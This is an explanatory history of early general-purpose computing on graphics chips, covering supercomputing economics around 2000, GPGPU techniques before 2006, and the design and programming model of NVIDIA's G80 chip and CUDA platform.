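# Early computing on graphics chips, and what NVIDIA and the supercomputing community expected of its markets

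## What were supercomputers and graphics chips like around 2000?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game images. In the early 2000s some researchers began to run scientific calculations on them, and NVIDIA, a Californian company that designs GPUs, turned the practice into a product line for supercomputers. Deep learning became a far larger use from about 2012. It trains neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, on large amounts of data. Around 2000, supercomputing and game graphics were separate businesses with different customers, and their chips differed even in how they stored numbers.

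### The machines and their ranking

High-performance computing (HPC) means computing on supercomputers and large clusters, mostly to simulate physical systems. The HPC community consists of the laboratories and universities that run these machines, the vendors that sell them, and the analysts and trade press that follow the business. According to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study that the Department of Energy requested, the government was the primary user of supercomputing in the United States. A handful of agencies bought the machines, including the Departments of Energy and Defense, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

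Several of the most powerful supercomputers simulated nuclear weapons, because the United States had stopped testing them. Others predicted climate, modelled the hot plasma in fusion reactors, simulated car crashes or helped search for oil. These fields use similar methods. Scientists divide space into a grid of cells, write equations for how the contents of each cell affect its neighbours, and step the whole grid forward in time. A finer grid gives a better answer but needs more arithmetic, so demand for computing power has no natural limit. One software vendor thought that car makers could use at least ten million times the computing power they had. The National Research Council listed twelve areas of application, which did not include neural networks, and warned that the list was far from complete.

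The usual measure of speed is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is one stored in scientific notation, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A gigaflops is a billion operations per second, a teraflops a trillion and a petaflops a thousand trillion.

Since 1993 the TOP500 project has used this measure to rank the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year. In its test, Linpack, a computer solves a dense system of linear equations, which has *n* equations in *n* unknowns, with nearly every unknown appearing in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prescribes a standard form of elimination that takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations. The score is that count divided by the running time. A system with a million unknowns requires roughly 670 quadrillion operations, which would take a machine sustaining one teraflops nearly eight days.

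The TOP500 rules also require 64-bit arithmetic throughout, and they exclude methods that compute a rough answer in lower precision and then refine it. A 64-bit (double-precision, or FP64) number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, compared with about seven for a 32-bit (single-precision, or FP32) number. Every operation rounds its result, and these small errors can add up over a long simulation, so many simulations need the longer format. A chip that handled only 32-bit numbers could not contribute to a machine's rank, however fast it was.

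A high TOP500 rank is weaker evidence of a machine's usefulness than it seems. TOP500 cautions that no single number reflects a system's overall performance. Its test problem is very regular, so most machines come close to their theoretical peak on it, while many scientific programs run far below that peak.

### Why supercomputers ran on mass-market chips

For about fifteen years after the Cray-1 appeared in the mid-1970s, the leading supercomputers used vector processors that their makers had designed for science. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The early ones were at least ten times faster than conventional computers of the day, according to *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022).

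Ordinary microprocessors caught up with supercomputers sooner than many in the field expected. In October 1989, Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the best microprocessors already beat supercomputers at scalar work, where the processor handles one number at a time. McCalpin (1989) quoted the claim in the online discussion *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, and the title became a name for the shift. Brooks used it again for a 1990 conference talk in which, according to *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026), he predicted that vector processors would fall behind, as they did. In 1997, ASCI Red, which cost about $46 million and was housed at Sandia National Laboratories, reached one teraflops with off-the-shelf Intel processors. In the *Cluster Computing White Paper* in 2000, Thomas Sterling of Caltech and NASA called clusters of commodity computers the fastest-growing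 class of high-performance computing system. By 2004, they made up most of the new entries on the TOP500.

The reason was mainly money. Designing a chip costs a lot and copying it costs little, so each chip gets cheaper as more are made. In *Custom vs Commodity Processors* (2005), Bill Dally, then a professor at Stanford University and later NVIDIA's chief scientist, estimated that a custom scientific processor would cost $5–10 million to develop and $100–200 for each further copy. At the upper figures, a run of 10,000 chips costs $1,200 apiece, of which $1,000 is the design. A run of 100,000 costs $300 apiece. Desktop processors sold in runs of about 100 million, so even a design bill many times larger added little to the price of each chip. Their makers could afford hand-tuned circuits and the newest factories, and supercomputer builders benefited without having to fund either.

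Supercomputer users could not get a chip that suited them. Their main complaint was memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data to the processor. The National Research Council compared three processors by how many 64-bit numbers each could fetch in the time of one arithmetic operation. Intel's 3.4 GHz Xeon could fetch 0.11, the Cray X1 0.33 and NEC's SX-6 0.5. Adding two freshly fetched numbers takes two fetches for one operation, so a program that did nothing else would run the Xeon at about 5 percent of its peak. Programs that reused the same numbers many times avoided the problem, because the chip could hold them in its cache, a small fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Programs that jumped around in memory ran even more slowly, because the Xeon fetched numbers in blocks of sixteen even when the program needed only one.

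The committee blamed the market for this, saying faster memory was technically feasible but too expensive without a product that sold in volume. It mentioned in passing one such product, the memory chips on graphics boards, which had several times the bandwidth of ordinary memory chips.

Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC built from custom vector processors for climate and earthquake research, started up in 2002 and led the TOP500 for more than two years. Reed and his co-authors put the investment at about $500 million, including the building. The machine alarmed American officials, but the National Research Council's committee doubted that such processors were viable products without heavy government support, and noted that two of the three Japanese companies making them had already stopped. An industry source in HPCwire's *Who's Driving High Performance Computing?* (2006) likewise said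 the market was too small to justify private investment in unique processor designs.

Dally disagreed, at least about the arithmetic. In October 2005 he found that 95 percent of the TOP500 supercomputers used commodity processors, and he thought most of their buyers had made a mistake. He argued that design costs came to less than a tenth of the price of a $100 million machine, and that a custom chip could outperform a commodity one twentyfold or more. His example was Merrimac, a Stanford design with 64 double-precision arithmetic units running at 1 GHz. On paper it delivered 128 gigaflops for about 25 watts, while Intel's Pentium 4 delivered 6.4 gigaflops for 100 watts. His application performance figures came from simulation, so they show what the design could do rather than what a laboratory would have got for its money. Still, the idea of combining many slow arithmetic units with fast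 memory was sound, and gamers were already buying chips built on a similar one.

### How a graphics chip draws a picture

A game describes its world as a list of triangles, and the GPU turns the list into an image in a fixed order of steps, the graphics pipeline. Owens, Houston and colleagues (2008), in *GPU Computing*, set them out as follows:

1. The chip takes the corners of the triangles, called vertices, and calculates where each one falls on the screen and how the lights in the scene affect it.
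2. It joins the vertices into triangles.
3. It works out which screen positions each triangle covers and creates a fragment, a candidate pixel, for each of them. This step is rasterization.
4. It computes a colour for every fragment, often with the help of a texture, an image stored in memory that the game drapes over a surface like wallpaper.
5. Where several fragments compete for one position, it usually keeps the one nearest the viewer. The result goes into the frame buffer, the area of memory that holds the finished picture for the display.

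Two features of this work shaped the hardware. First, vertices do not depend on one another, and fragments mostly don't either, so a chip can process as many at once as it has units for. Second, no single pixel is urgent. A game that shows 60 images a second has about 16 milliseconds for each, while a processor completes an operation in nanoseconds. Owens and his co-authors put the gap between human vision and processor speed at a factor of a million. An operation might take about 20 cycles in an ordinary processor and thousands in a GPU, but the player would not notice as long as the GPU still produced enough pixels.

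An ordinary processor, or CPU, has to finish a single chain of instructions, called a thread, quickly, because each step usually depends on the last. Its designers devote much of the chip to large caches and elaborate control circuits. GPU designers could leave most of that out and use the space for arithmetic units. When one pixel had to wait for its texture to arrive from memory, the chip worked on others. NVIDIA's *Next Generation GPU Architecture* (2009), presented at a supercomputing conference, contrasted a CPU running about ten threads fast with a GPU running about 10,000.

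Until 2001, graphics chips were of little use to scientists because the steps of the pipeline were fixed in the circuitry. A programmer could choose the position and colour of a lamp but not the formula for how its light reflected off a surface. Game developers wanted more varied effects, so manufacturers replaced parts of the pipeline with units that ran short programs written by the developers, called shaders. NVIDIA's GeForce 3 introduced shaders for vertices in February 2001. The Radeon 9700 from its rival ATI (July 2002) and NVIDIA's GeForce FX (January 2003) made the fragment stage fully programmable too. The chip runs the same shader on every vertex or fragment, and in the basic scheme one run cannot pass data to another.

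The number format changed along with the shaders. Older chips stored each colour component as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is too coarse for physics. The Radeon 9700 calculated with 24-bit floating-point numbers and the GeForce FX with 32-bit ones, and games didn't need more precision than that.

Nor did they need error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each number so that the hardware can detect and repair a bit that has flipped by accident. In a game a flipped bit might spoil one pixel for a sixtieth of a second. In a simulation that runs for weeks it can corrupt everything that follows, and nobody may notice. NVIDIA's 2009 presentation described ECC as a "must have" for many computing applications and cited customers' feedback. Its comparison of three generations of chip shows how late both features came:

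| NVIDIA chip | Single-precision operations per clock cycle | Double-precision operations per clock cycle | ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| G80 (2006) | 128 | none | no |
| GT200 (2008) | 240 | 30 | no |
| Fermi (announced 2009) | 512 | 256 | yes |

### The stall in clock speeds

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. For decades clock speeds rose so dependably that people planned on further increases. In November 2003, *Recent development and perspectives of machines for lattice QCD*, a review of computers for particle physics, still described clock speeds as doubling every 21 months.

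The rise in clock speeds had in fact just ended. Herb Sutter explained why to programmers in early 2005, in the Dr. Dobb's magazine article *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*. Intel's chips had passed 2 GHz in August 2001 and on the old trend would have reached 10 GHz by the time he wrote, but they had reached only 3.4 GHz. Intel had given up its plans for a 4 GHz chip in autumn 2004. Faster clocks produced too much heat, drew too much power and let too much current leak. Transistors kept shrinking, however, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put two or more processors, or cores, on each chip. Sutter warned that most existing programs would gain almost nothing from the extra cores, since they were written to do one thing at a time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) confirmed that power consumption limited the speed of a single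 processor.

From 1988 to 2004, the floating-point speed of commodity microprocessors grew by 59 percent a year. At that rate, a special chip that starts out ten times faster loses its lead in five years, and anyone who rewrote their programs for it has to start again, so it often made sense to wait for faster ordinary processors. That changed once ordinary processors improved mainly by adding cores. Scientists then had to rewrite their programs to run in parallel anyway, and GPUs took the same parallelism further. By late 2006, NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 GTX could sustain over 330 gigaflops in single precision and read its memory at more than 80 gigabytes per second, over twice the rate of the Cray X1 processor from a few years before.

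A GPU cannot run a computer by itself, so it serves as an accelerator, a chip that does the heavy calculation while the main processor (CPU) handles the rest.

### Timeline, 1999 to 2016

- **1999:** NVIDIA launches the GeForce 256. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, call it the first GPU.
- **2001:** The GeForce 3 lets game developers write their own vertex shaders.
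- **2002:** The Earth Simulator takes first place on the TOP500. ATI's Radeon 9700 brings floating-point arithmetic to fragment shaders.
- **2004:** Intel abandons its 4 GHz processor.
- **2006:** NVIDIA announces CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs in a form of the C language.
- **2009:** NVIDIA presents Fermi, its first GPU design with error-correcting memory.
- **2012:** Titan, a Cray supercomputer with NVIDIA GPUs, reaches 17.6 petaflops, a milestone in the chronology of Bell (2015), in *Supercomputers The Amazing Race*. In the same year AlexNet, a neural network that its authors trained on GPUs, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
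- **2016:** NVIDIA brings out its Pascal generation, which, as Peddie (2025), in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI*, notes, added 16-bit arithmetic to speed up the training of neural networks.

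## How did researchers compute on graphics chips before 2006?

Before 2006 a GPU accepted only graphics commands, so researchers had to express their calculations as drawing instructions. They did this because the chips were fast and cheap. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) reports that an ATI Radeon X800 XT card cost $447 in June 2005 and could sustain over 63 gigaflops, compared with a theoretical peak of 14.8 gigaflops for a 3.7 GHz Pentium 4.

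The practice was called GPGPU, for general-purpose computing on GPUs. Mark Harris is usually credited with coining the name around 2002, when he was a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina. He also started the website GPGPU.org and later joined NVIDIA.

### The texture-and-shader method

Suppose a scientist wants to simulate how heat spreads through a metal plate, on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. At each time step, every cell takes on the average temperature of its four neighbours. An ordinary program would visit the cells one after another in a loop. Harris (2005), in *Mapping Computational Concepts to GPUs*, matched the parts of such a loop to features of the graphics pipeline. For the metal plate, the procedure runs as follows:

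1. The program loads the temperatures into a texture, with one cell where a picture would have one pixel.
2. The programmer writes the body of the loop as a pixel shader, which normally computes the colour of a fragment. Here it fetches four neighbouring values from the texture and outputs their average. GPGPU researchers called such a small program, which the chip runs many times in parallel on different data, a kernel.
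3. The program tells the GPU to draw a rectangle of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, face-on to the viewer. The rasterizer turns it into 1,048,576 fragments, and the chip runs the shader once for each of them.
4. The resulting "colours" go into a second texture in graphics memory instead of onto the screen.
5. The two textures swap roles, and the program draws the rectangle again for the next time step. After the last step, the CPU reads the finished texture back as if it were an image.

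One trip through the pipeline is called a pass. Some calculations needed several passes to produce a single number. To add up every value in the grid, for example, a shader replaced each two-by-two block of values with its sum, which halved the grid's width and height. Ten passes reduced 1,024 by 1,024 values to one.

### What the method ruled out

A pixel shader could read from any address in a texture, which programmers call gather, but it could write only to its own pixel because the pipeline fixed each fragment's position before the shader started. It could not scatter, which means writing to an address computed as the program runs. An ordinary program uses scatter to build a histogram, adding one to the matching bin for each measurement. With a pixel shader, programmers had to search through the measurements for each bin, or attach an address to every result and sort the results afterwards.

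A shader could write only once, when it finished, and even on the newest chips of 2005 it could output at most sixteen numbers. Its length was also limited. Each generation of chips allowed more instructions, but vertex shaders on NVIDIA's GeForce4 of 2002 could still have only 128. Programmers split longer calculations into passes, sometimes dozens, and each pass had to store its intermediate results in memory for the next to read.

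Branching inside a shader was slow because pixel shaders ran in lockstep. If fragments in a group took different sides of an "if", the chip ran both sides for all of them and discarded the unneeded results. The cells at the edge of the metal plate have fewer than four neighbours and need a different rule. To avoid testing for the edge in every cell, programmers drew a slightly smaller rectangle with one shader for the interior, then drew lines along the border with another.

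Number formats also limited what GPUs could compute. GPUs had no integers, and ATI's 24-bit floating-point format represented whole numbers exactly only up to 131,072. The plate had more cells than that, so a program had to find each cell by row and column instead of by a single number. NVIDIA's 32-bit format reached 16,777,216. The lack of integers and bitwise operations made GPUs a poor fit for most cryptography. GPUs also lacked double precision, and Owens and colleagues wrote that this hampered or prevented their use for many very large scientific problems.

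Debugging was also awkward. Microsoft's shader debugger could pause a program and display its variables, but only by emulating the GPU in software. Many programmers drew intermediate values on the screen as colours and looked for anything odd.

### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication was an early test of computing on graphics chips. Much numerical software relies on it, and it seems ideal for a parallel chip because no entry of the result depends on any other. Larsen and McAllister (2001), in *Fast matrix multiplies using graphics hardware*, presented a version at that year's Supercomputing conference, before pixel shaders had floating-point arithmetic. They arranged the individual products in an imaginary cube and had the GPU draw it using textures and blending. Blending normally mixes a transparent surface with whatever is behind it, but here it added the products. They reported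 a speedup, but the colour values of the time were too coarse for most real uses. They described their work as "a technique ready for technology on the horizon".

A year later, a group at the University of Washington partly avoided the precision problem by using vertex shaders, which already calculated in floating point. Thompson, Hahn and Oskin (2002), in *Using Modern Graphics Architectures for General-Purpose Computing*, compared a GeForce4 Ti4600, then NVIDIA's fastest consumer chip, with a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4. On matrices of 1,500 by 1,500, the GPU was 3.2 times faster. This probably overstates the GPU's advantage, since the Pentium ran plain C++ code and both programs seem to have used the simplest method. The results also lost precision when they were read back, because they could only be retrieved as pixels with 8 bits per colour.

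Their simpler tests show more about when a GPU is faster. Computing log(π*x*³) for ten million numbers took 13 instructions per number, and the GPU was 6.4 times faster. Computing *x*⁵⁰ took 49 instructions, and the GPU was 16.7 times faster. In a third test, the group raised the number of multiplications from 10 to 120, and the GPU's running time only tripled. The GPU evidently spent most of its time moving data, so extra arithmetic added relatively little time. In some tests on vectors of 10,000 numbers, the overhead cancelled the GPU's advantage.

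Harris expressed this as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations divided by the number of words (stored numbers) that move between memory and chip. It had to be high for GPUs to perform well. By this measure, matrix multiplication should suit them very well. When two matrices with *n* = 1,024 rows and columns are multiplied, each entry of the product combines a row of the first with a column of the second, which takes 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions. The whole product therefore takes about 2*n*³ operations, or 2.1 billion. The two inputs and the result hold only 3*n*² numbers, about 3.1 million. If each number crossed between memory and chip once, the chip would do about 680 operations per number, and memory speed would hardly matter.

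A naive shader falls far short of this. To compute each entry, it fetches 1,024 numbers from a row and 1,024 from a column. Over all entries, that comes to 2*n*³ fetches, or one per operation. At that ratio, a chip would need to fetch 63 billion four-byte numbers, or 252 gigabytes, per second to reach 63 gigaflops. NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 Ultra, a rival of the X800 XT, sustained 35.2 gigabytes per second from its memory. Without help from a cache, that rate would support 8.8 gigaflops, less than the Pentium 4's peak.

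The standard remedy is to compute the result in blocks of *b* by *b* entries. At each step the program fetches *b* numbers from each input matrix and multiplies every number from one by every number from the other, so it uses each fetched number *b* times. This reduces the number of fetches to 2*n*³/*b*.

| Block size *b* | Numbers fetched for *n* = 1,024 | Operations per number fetched | Data rate needed for 63 gigaflops |
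|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 2.1 billion | 1 | 252 GB/s |
| 4 | 537 million | 4 | 63 GB/s |
| 32 | 67 million | 32 | 8 GB/s |

A CPU can easily multiply matrices in large blocks. Three blocks of 32 by 32 single-precision numbers take up 12 kilobytes, which fits in a cache, so a Pentium 4 running at its full 14.8 gigaflops would need less than 2 gigabytes per second from main memory. On a GPU, one run of a shader could not pass fetched numbers to another, and its sixteen outputs limited a block to 4 by 4. Any further reuse depended on the chip's texture cache. Hall, Carr and Hart (2003), in *Cache and bandwidth aware matrix multiplication on the GPU*, looked for ways to multiply large matrices within these limits.

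In *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication*, Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan (2004) concluded that GPU versions remained inefficient mainly because of that cache. They compared the two kinds of chip with each reading from its closest cache. The GPU could do more arithmetic per clock cycle than the CPU but fetch less data, so its arithmetic units had to wait for data even when every number was already in the cache. They expected the same problem in any calculation that reuses its inputs heavily.

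The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had a similar problem. Owens and colleagues reported that GPU versions could match a well-tuned CPU program only by processing two transforms at once. They blamed limited memory bandwidth and the lack of effective caching.

### Simulations on grids

GPUs had better prospects on problems where caches were of little use to CPUs either. When scientists write the equations of a grid simulation as a matrix, the result is usually sparse, meaning that nearly every entry is zero, because each cell depends only on its neighbours. For a 512 by 512 grid, the matrix has 262,144 rows and as many columns, or about 69 billion entries, but in typical problems the non-zero entries lie on five or six diagonals. Multiplying the matrix by a vector uses each non-zero entry once, for one multiplication and one addition, so a cache helps little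 and a graphics card's fast memory is an advantage.

Researchers began working on such problems before graphics chips had floating-point shaders. Martin Rumpf and Robert Strzodka solved simple heat equations on GPUs in 2001, and Strzodka later combined pairs of 8-bit colour channels to imitate 16-bit numbers. Progress was quick once floating-point shaders arrived. In the summer of 2003, four separate papers described solving the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, on graphics chips.

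One of the four was by Bolz, Farmer and colleagues, whose *Sparse Matrix Solvers on the GPU* (2003) presented two general-purpose solvers for NVIDIA's GeForce FX. The first used the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. The second used multigrid, which moves between coarse and fine versions of the grid to quickly reduce errors that stretch across the whole grid. They applied the solvers to fluids and to smoothing three-dimensional models.

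In *Linear Algebra Operators for GPU Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, Krüger and Westermann of the Technical University of Munich stored each diagonal of a sparse matrix as a square texture, because the cards of the time drew square textures about twice as fast as long thin ones. To multiply the matrix by a vector, the GPU drew a rectangle for each diagonal and added the results, and it could handle several diagonals in one pass. They packaged these operations so that other programmers could use them without knowing about the underlying graphics. A conjugate gradient solver then took fewer than 20 lines of C++. A two-dimensional flow simulation using these operations, on a grid of 512 by 128 cells, ran at about 200 frames per second on a Radeon X800.

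That is fast enough to watch water or smoke move, which was a large part of the purpose. Both papers came from computer graphics research, and Krüger and Westermann counted it as a benefit that the result was already on the graphics card, ready for display. Their chip, a Radeon 9800, calculated with 24 bits, which was less of a problem for an animator than for an engineer who had to trust the fifth digit.

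In 2003, Aaron Lefohn and others wrote a GPU program that traces the surface of an organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan. It ran 10 to 15 times faster than a highly optimized CPU program. In a user study, people with little training used it to outline brain tumours in about six minutes, as accurately as experts who had spent hours doing it by hand. Much of the time saved came from the semi-automatic method, but the GPU made the method fast enough for users to steer interactively.

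The project that most resembled supercomputing was at Stony Brook University in New York. *GPU Cluster for High Performance Computing* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulation of how airborne contaminants would spread around Times Square. It used the lattice Boltzmann method, which represents a fluid as packets that move between neighbouring cells in a few fixed directions. The group divided a grid of 480 by 400 by 80 cells, about 15 million in total, among 30 computers with GPUs. Each time step took 0.31 seconds, 4.6 times faster than the group's program for a CPU cluster.

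All such ratios depend on how much effort went into the CPU program. Owens and colleagues, several of whom had done early GPGPU work, admitted that in the first papers researchers often treated running on a GPU as an end in itself and neglected to compare their programs with the best CPU code. They credited the matrix study by Fatahalian and colleagues with helping to raise the standard.

### Stream processing and Brook

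At Stanford, Bill Dally's group instead designed chips for parallel calculation from the start. They organized programs as streams and kernels. A stream is a long sequence of similar items, such as pixels or grid cells, and a kernel is an operation the chip applies to each item. Because the programmer states in advance which data each kernel will need, the chip can fetch it early and keep its arithmetic units busy.

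The group first built Imagine, a prototype for processing images and other media, and then designed Merrimac, the double-precision scientific processor that Dally defended in 2005. Both designs included a large on-chip memory for streams, so one kernel's output could be passed to the next without going through main memory. GPUs of the time had the advantage of being sold in shops, and they fitted the same model in most respects, but they lacked this memory. Running ten kernels in a row on a GPU meant writing ten textures to graphics memory and reading each one back.

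Brook began as a programming language for stream processors like these. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) adapted it to graphics chips. Existing shader languages, such as NVIDIA's Cg, resembled C but still required scientists to think about vertices, fragments and textures. Brook added streams and kernels to C without exposing those graphics concepts. To multiply every element of *x* by a constant *a* and add the matching element of *y*, a programmer declared *x*, *y* and the result as streams, wrote a kernel whose body was essentially "result = a*x + y", and called it like any other function. Brook's compiler turned the kernel into a shader, and its runtime software put the streams into textures and drew the rectangle.

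The Stanford team tried Brook on that operation and four other tasks: matrix-vector multiplication, image segmentation, Fourier transforms and ray tracing, which makes pictures by following rays of light. The Brook programs ran about as fast as GPU code written by hand, and up to seven times faster than the CPU versions.

Brook hid the graphics commands, but programmers still had to work within the limits of the hardware. In a 2005 chapter for programmers, Buck warned that GPUs were primarily for "interactive rendering, not computation", and that memory bandwidth and number formats could cause problems. By then he was moving toward work on the hardware as well, at NVIDIA.

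### What the researchers expected

In 2002, Thompson and colleagues wrote that if graphics chips kept improving at the same pace, it might not be unusual within a few years to find clusters of cheap PCs in a biotechnology company's server room, each with several video cards chosen for calculation. They could also imagine thin "blade" servers built around graphics chips instead of CPUs. They suggested that manufacturers could enlarge their market with a few hardware changes, such as faster data transfer and better control over precision. The Stony Brook cluster appeared two years later, though at a university rather than a company. Its builders had further scientific simulations in mind, including cellular automata, solvers for differential equations, and the finite element methods that engineers use to calculate stresses.

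By 2005 the range of uses had widened. Owens and colleagues covered database queries, medical imaging and audio effects, and mentioned work on option pricing and protein folding. Their early examples included one sentence on neural networks, about a 1998 experiment. In *GPU Gems 2*, Harris expected "a wider variety, with even better performance".

The survey was optimistic because graphics performance had been growing by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 a year, depending on the measure, against about 1.4 for CPUs. It also described this as doubling roughly every six months, but those rates mean doubling every 10 to 16 months. Even at 1.7 times a year, a GPU would double its lead over a CPU in about three and a half years.

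The survey was more cautious about hardware, and too cautious about double precision, which it put "on the distant horizon at best." It told computational scientists not to count on getting double precision or a Fortran compiler by waiting a generation or two, but NVIDIA shipped a chip with double-precision units in 2008. The survey predicted that GPUs would become more general, but only up to a point, because neither manufacturers nor customers would want to give up graphics performance. It said the Cell processor, which IBM, Sony and Toshiba were about to bring to the mass market, might turn out to be better suited to general-purpose computing.

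## What did NVIDIA's CUDA platform change, and why was it built?

On 8 November 2006 NVIDIA launched the GeForce 8800, a graphics card with a new chip called the G80. The company also introduced CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture), which let people program the chip in a form of C, so scientists no longer had to describe a calculation as a picture. In its announcement, NVIDIA (2006) listed product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses, and promised speeds up to 100 times those of traditional approaches. But NVIDIA was initially aiming the cards, which cost $599 and $449, at "hardcore gamers", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006).

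ATI had announced a similar plan, Stream Computing, on 29 September. In *2007: ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status*, Newton (2007) thought NVIDIA was still ahead, because ATI had presented a direction and some research results while NVIDIA was offering programmers a C compiler.

### The G80 chip

Earlier NVIDIA chips had separate processors for vertices and pixels. In *NVIDIA Tesla*, Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008) explain why the company abandoned this design. Pixel processors usually outnumbered vertex processors by about three to one, but no fixed ratio suited every scene. Large triangles cover many pixels and left the vertex processors mostly idle, while small triangles left the pixel processors mostly idle. Microsoft's new graphics standard, DirectX 10, made the ratio even harder to choose by adding another programmable stage. NVIDIA's G80 chip therefore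 used one kind of processor for all shaders and shifted work among the processors as the scene required.

A processor that can run any shader is close to being able to run any program. NVIDIA's engineers added most of what C needs, including integer arithmetic and instructions that read or write any address in graphics memory. They also gave the processors a small on-chip memory for sharing data. A separate driver, which AnandTech's *General Purpose Processing* described at the launch, let computing programs bypass the graphics software.

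The G80 had 128 simple processors, later known as CUDA cores, in 16 groups of eight. Each group, or streaming multiprocessor, had its own instruction unit, 16 kilobytes of shared memory and a set of registers to hold the numbers its cores were working on. The cores ran at 1.35 GHz on the faster card, and each could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, for a peak of 128 × 2 × 1.35, or about 346 gigaflops, in single precision only. AnandTech's *G80* reported that the chip had 681 million transistors, compared with 278 million in NVIDIA's previous high-end GPU.

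### Threads, blocks and grids

A CUDA program starts on the CPU and runs its heavy calculations on the GPU as kernels. The programmer writes a kernel as an ordinary C function for a single thread, which typically computes one element of the result, and specifies how many threads to run. The threads are grouped into blocks of up to 512, and the blocks of one kernel launch form a grid.

Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008), in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, illustrate this with an operation that the Brook team had also used, *ax* + *y*. For a million elements, it looks like this in pseudocode:

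```
kernel scale_and_add(n, a, x, y):
    i = block_number * threads_per_block + thread_number
    if i < n:
        y[i] = a * x[i] + y[i]

main program, on the CPU:
    copy x and y to the graphics card
    run scale_and_add(1000000, a, x, y)
        on 3907 blocks of 256 threads
    copy y back
```

The kernel has no loop. Each thread computes the index of its element from its block and thread numbers, so thread 5 of block 10 handles element 2,565. The "if" is necessary because 3,907 blocks contain 1,000,192 threads, 192 more than there are elements.

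The chip assigns each block to one multiprocessor. Threads in the same block can exchange data through shared memory and wait for one another at a barrier, a point in the program that no thread may pass until all the block's threads have reached it. Different blocks have no such barrier, and the program must give the right answer whatever order they run in. This restriction lets the same program run on a GPU of any size. A cheap chip with one multiprocessor works through the 3,907 blocks a few at a time, while the G80 spreads them over sixteen. When NVIDIA moved from 128 cores to 240 in 2008, it said in its slides for that year's Hot Chips conference that customers' C code could run twice as fast without changes.

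Threads could also write to any address, which pixel shaders could not do. Later chips in the G80 family added atomic operations, which read, change and rewrite a number in one indivisible step. Thousands of threads could then add to the bins of one histogram without overwriting each other's counts.

With CUDA, one kernel could add up a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 values, which had taken ten passes through the graphics pipeline. Each of 4,096 blocks loads 256 values into shared memory. First, 128 threads each add two values, then 64 threads do the same with those sums, and so on, with the intermediate values staying on the chip. After eight steps, one thread holds the block's sum and adds it to the overall total with an atomic operation.

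### Warps and memory delays

A multiprocessor issues each instruction at once to a group of 32 threads, which NVIDIA named a warp after the parallel threads on a loom. Since a G80 multiprocessor has eight cores, one instruction for a warp takes four clock cycles.

When threads in a warp take different sides of an "if", the multiprocessor still has to run both sides, but earlier GPUs did this over much larger groups. In the simulation of a heated plate, only warps that contain a cell at the edge would have to run both rules, so there was less reason to treat the border separately.

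Memory delays were a bigger concern, because a read from graphics memory can take hundreds of cycles. Like earlier GPUs, the G80 switches to other work while it waits. Each multiprocessor holds up to 24 warps, or 768 threads, to switch among. Switching takes no time because the values of all these threads normally stay in registers.

Suppose a read takes 400 cycles. While one warp waits, the other 23 can issue one instruction each, which fills 92 cycles, so the cores stay busy if every warp has four or five instructions to run between reads. Switching between warps hides the delay but does not increase the rate at which memory delivers data. The scale-and-add kernel moves twelve bytes for every two operations. The faster GeForce 8800 can move 86.4 gigabytes per second, which limits the kernel to about 14 gigaflops, or 4 percent of the peak.

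Speed also depends on which addresses the threads read. If the threads of a warp read numbers stored next to each other, the hardware can merge their requests into a few larger ones. A programmer who ignores warps still gets correct results, but possibly much more slowly.

### Matrix multiplication in shared memory

The simplest CUDA program for matrix multiplication uses one thread per entry of the result and, like the naive shader, fetches one number per operation. In slides for a university course, Kirk and Hwu (2009) calculated that memory would limit it to 21.6 gigaflops on the G80 and reported that it reached about 15. *Optimization Principles and Application Performance Evaluation of a Multithreaded GPU Using CUDA* (Ryoo, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2008) reports a measured speed of 10.58 gigaflops for matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000.

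Shared memory makes the blocked method practical. For matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 and tiles of 16 by 16, it works as follows:

1. The program launches 4,096 blocks of 256 threads. Each block computes one 16 by 16 square of the result, and each thread one entry in it.
2. Every thread copies one number from each input matrix into shared memory. Together the threads have now loaded a 16 by 16 tile of each matrix.
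3. The threads wait at a barrier until both tiles are complete.
4. Each thread multiplies one row of the first tile by one column of the second, which takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, and adds the result to a running total. It reads all these numbers from shared memory.
5. The threads wait at a second barrier, so that none of them overwrites a number that another still needs. Then they load the next pair of tiles. After 64 pairs, each thread writes its total to graphics memory.

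Sixteen threads use each number that the block fetches, so fetches fall to 134 million. The limit set by memory rises from 21.6 gigaflops to about 346, which happens to equal the chip's peak. Real programs stayed below that because they also needed instructions for loops, addresses and reads from shared memory. NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming Guide Version 1.1* includes such a program and says it is meant to teach rather than to run as fast as possible.

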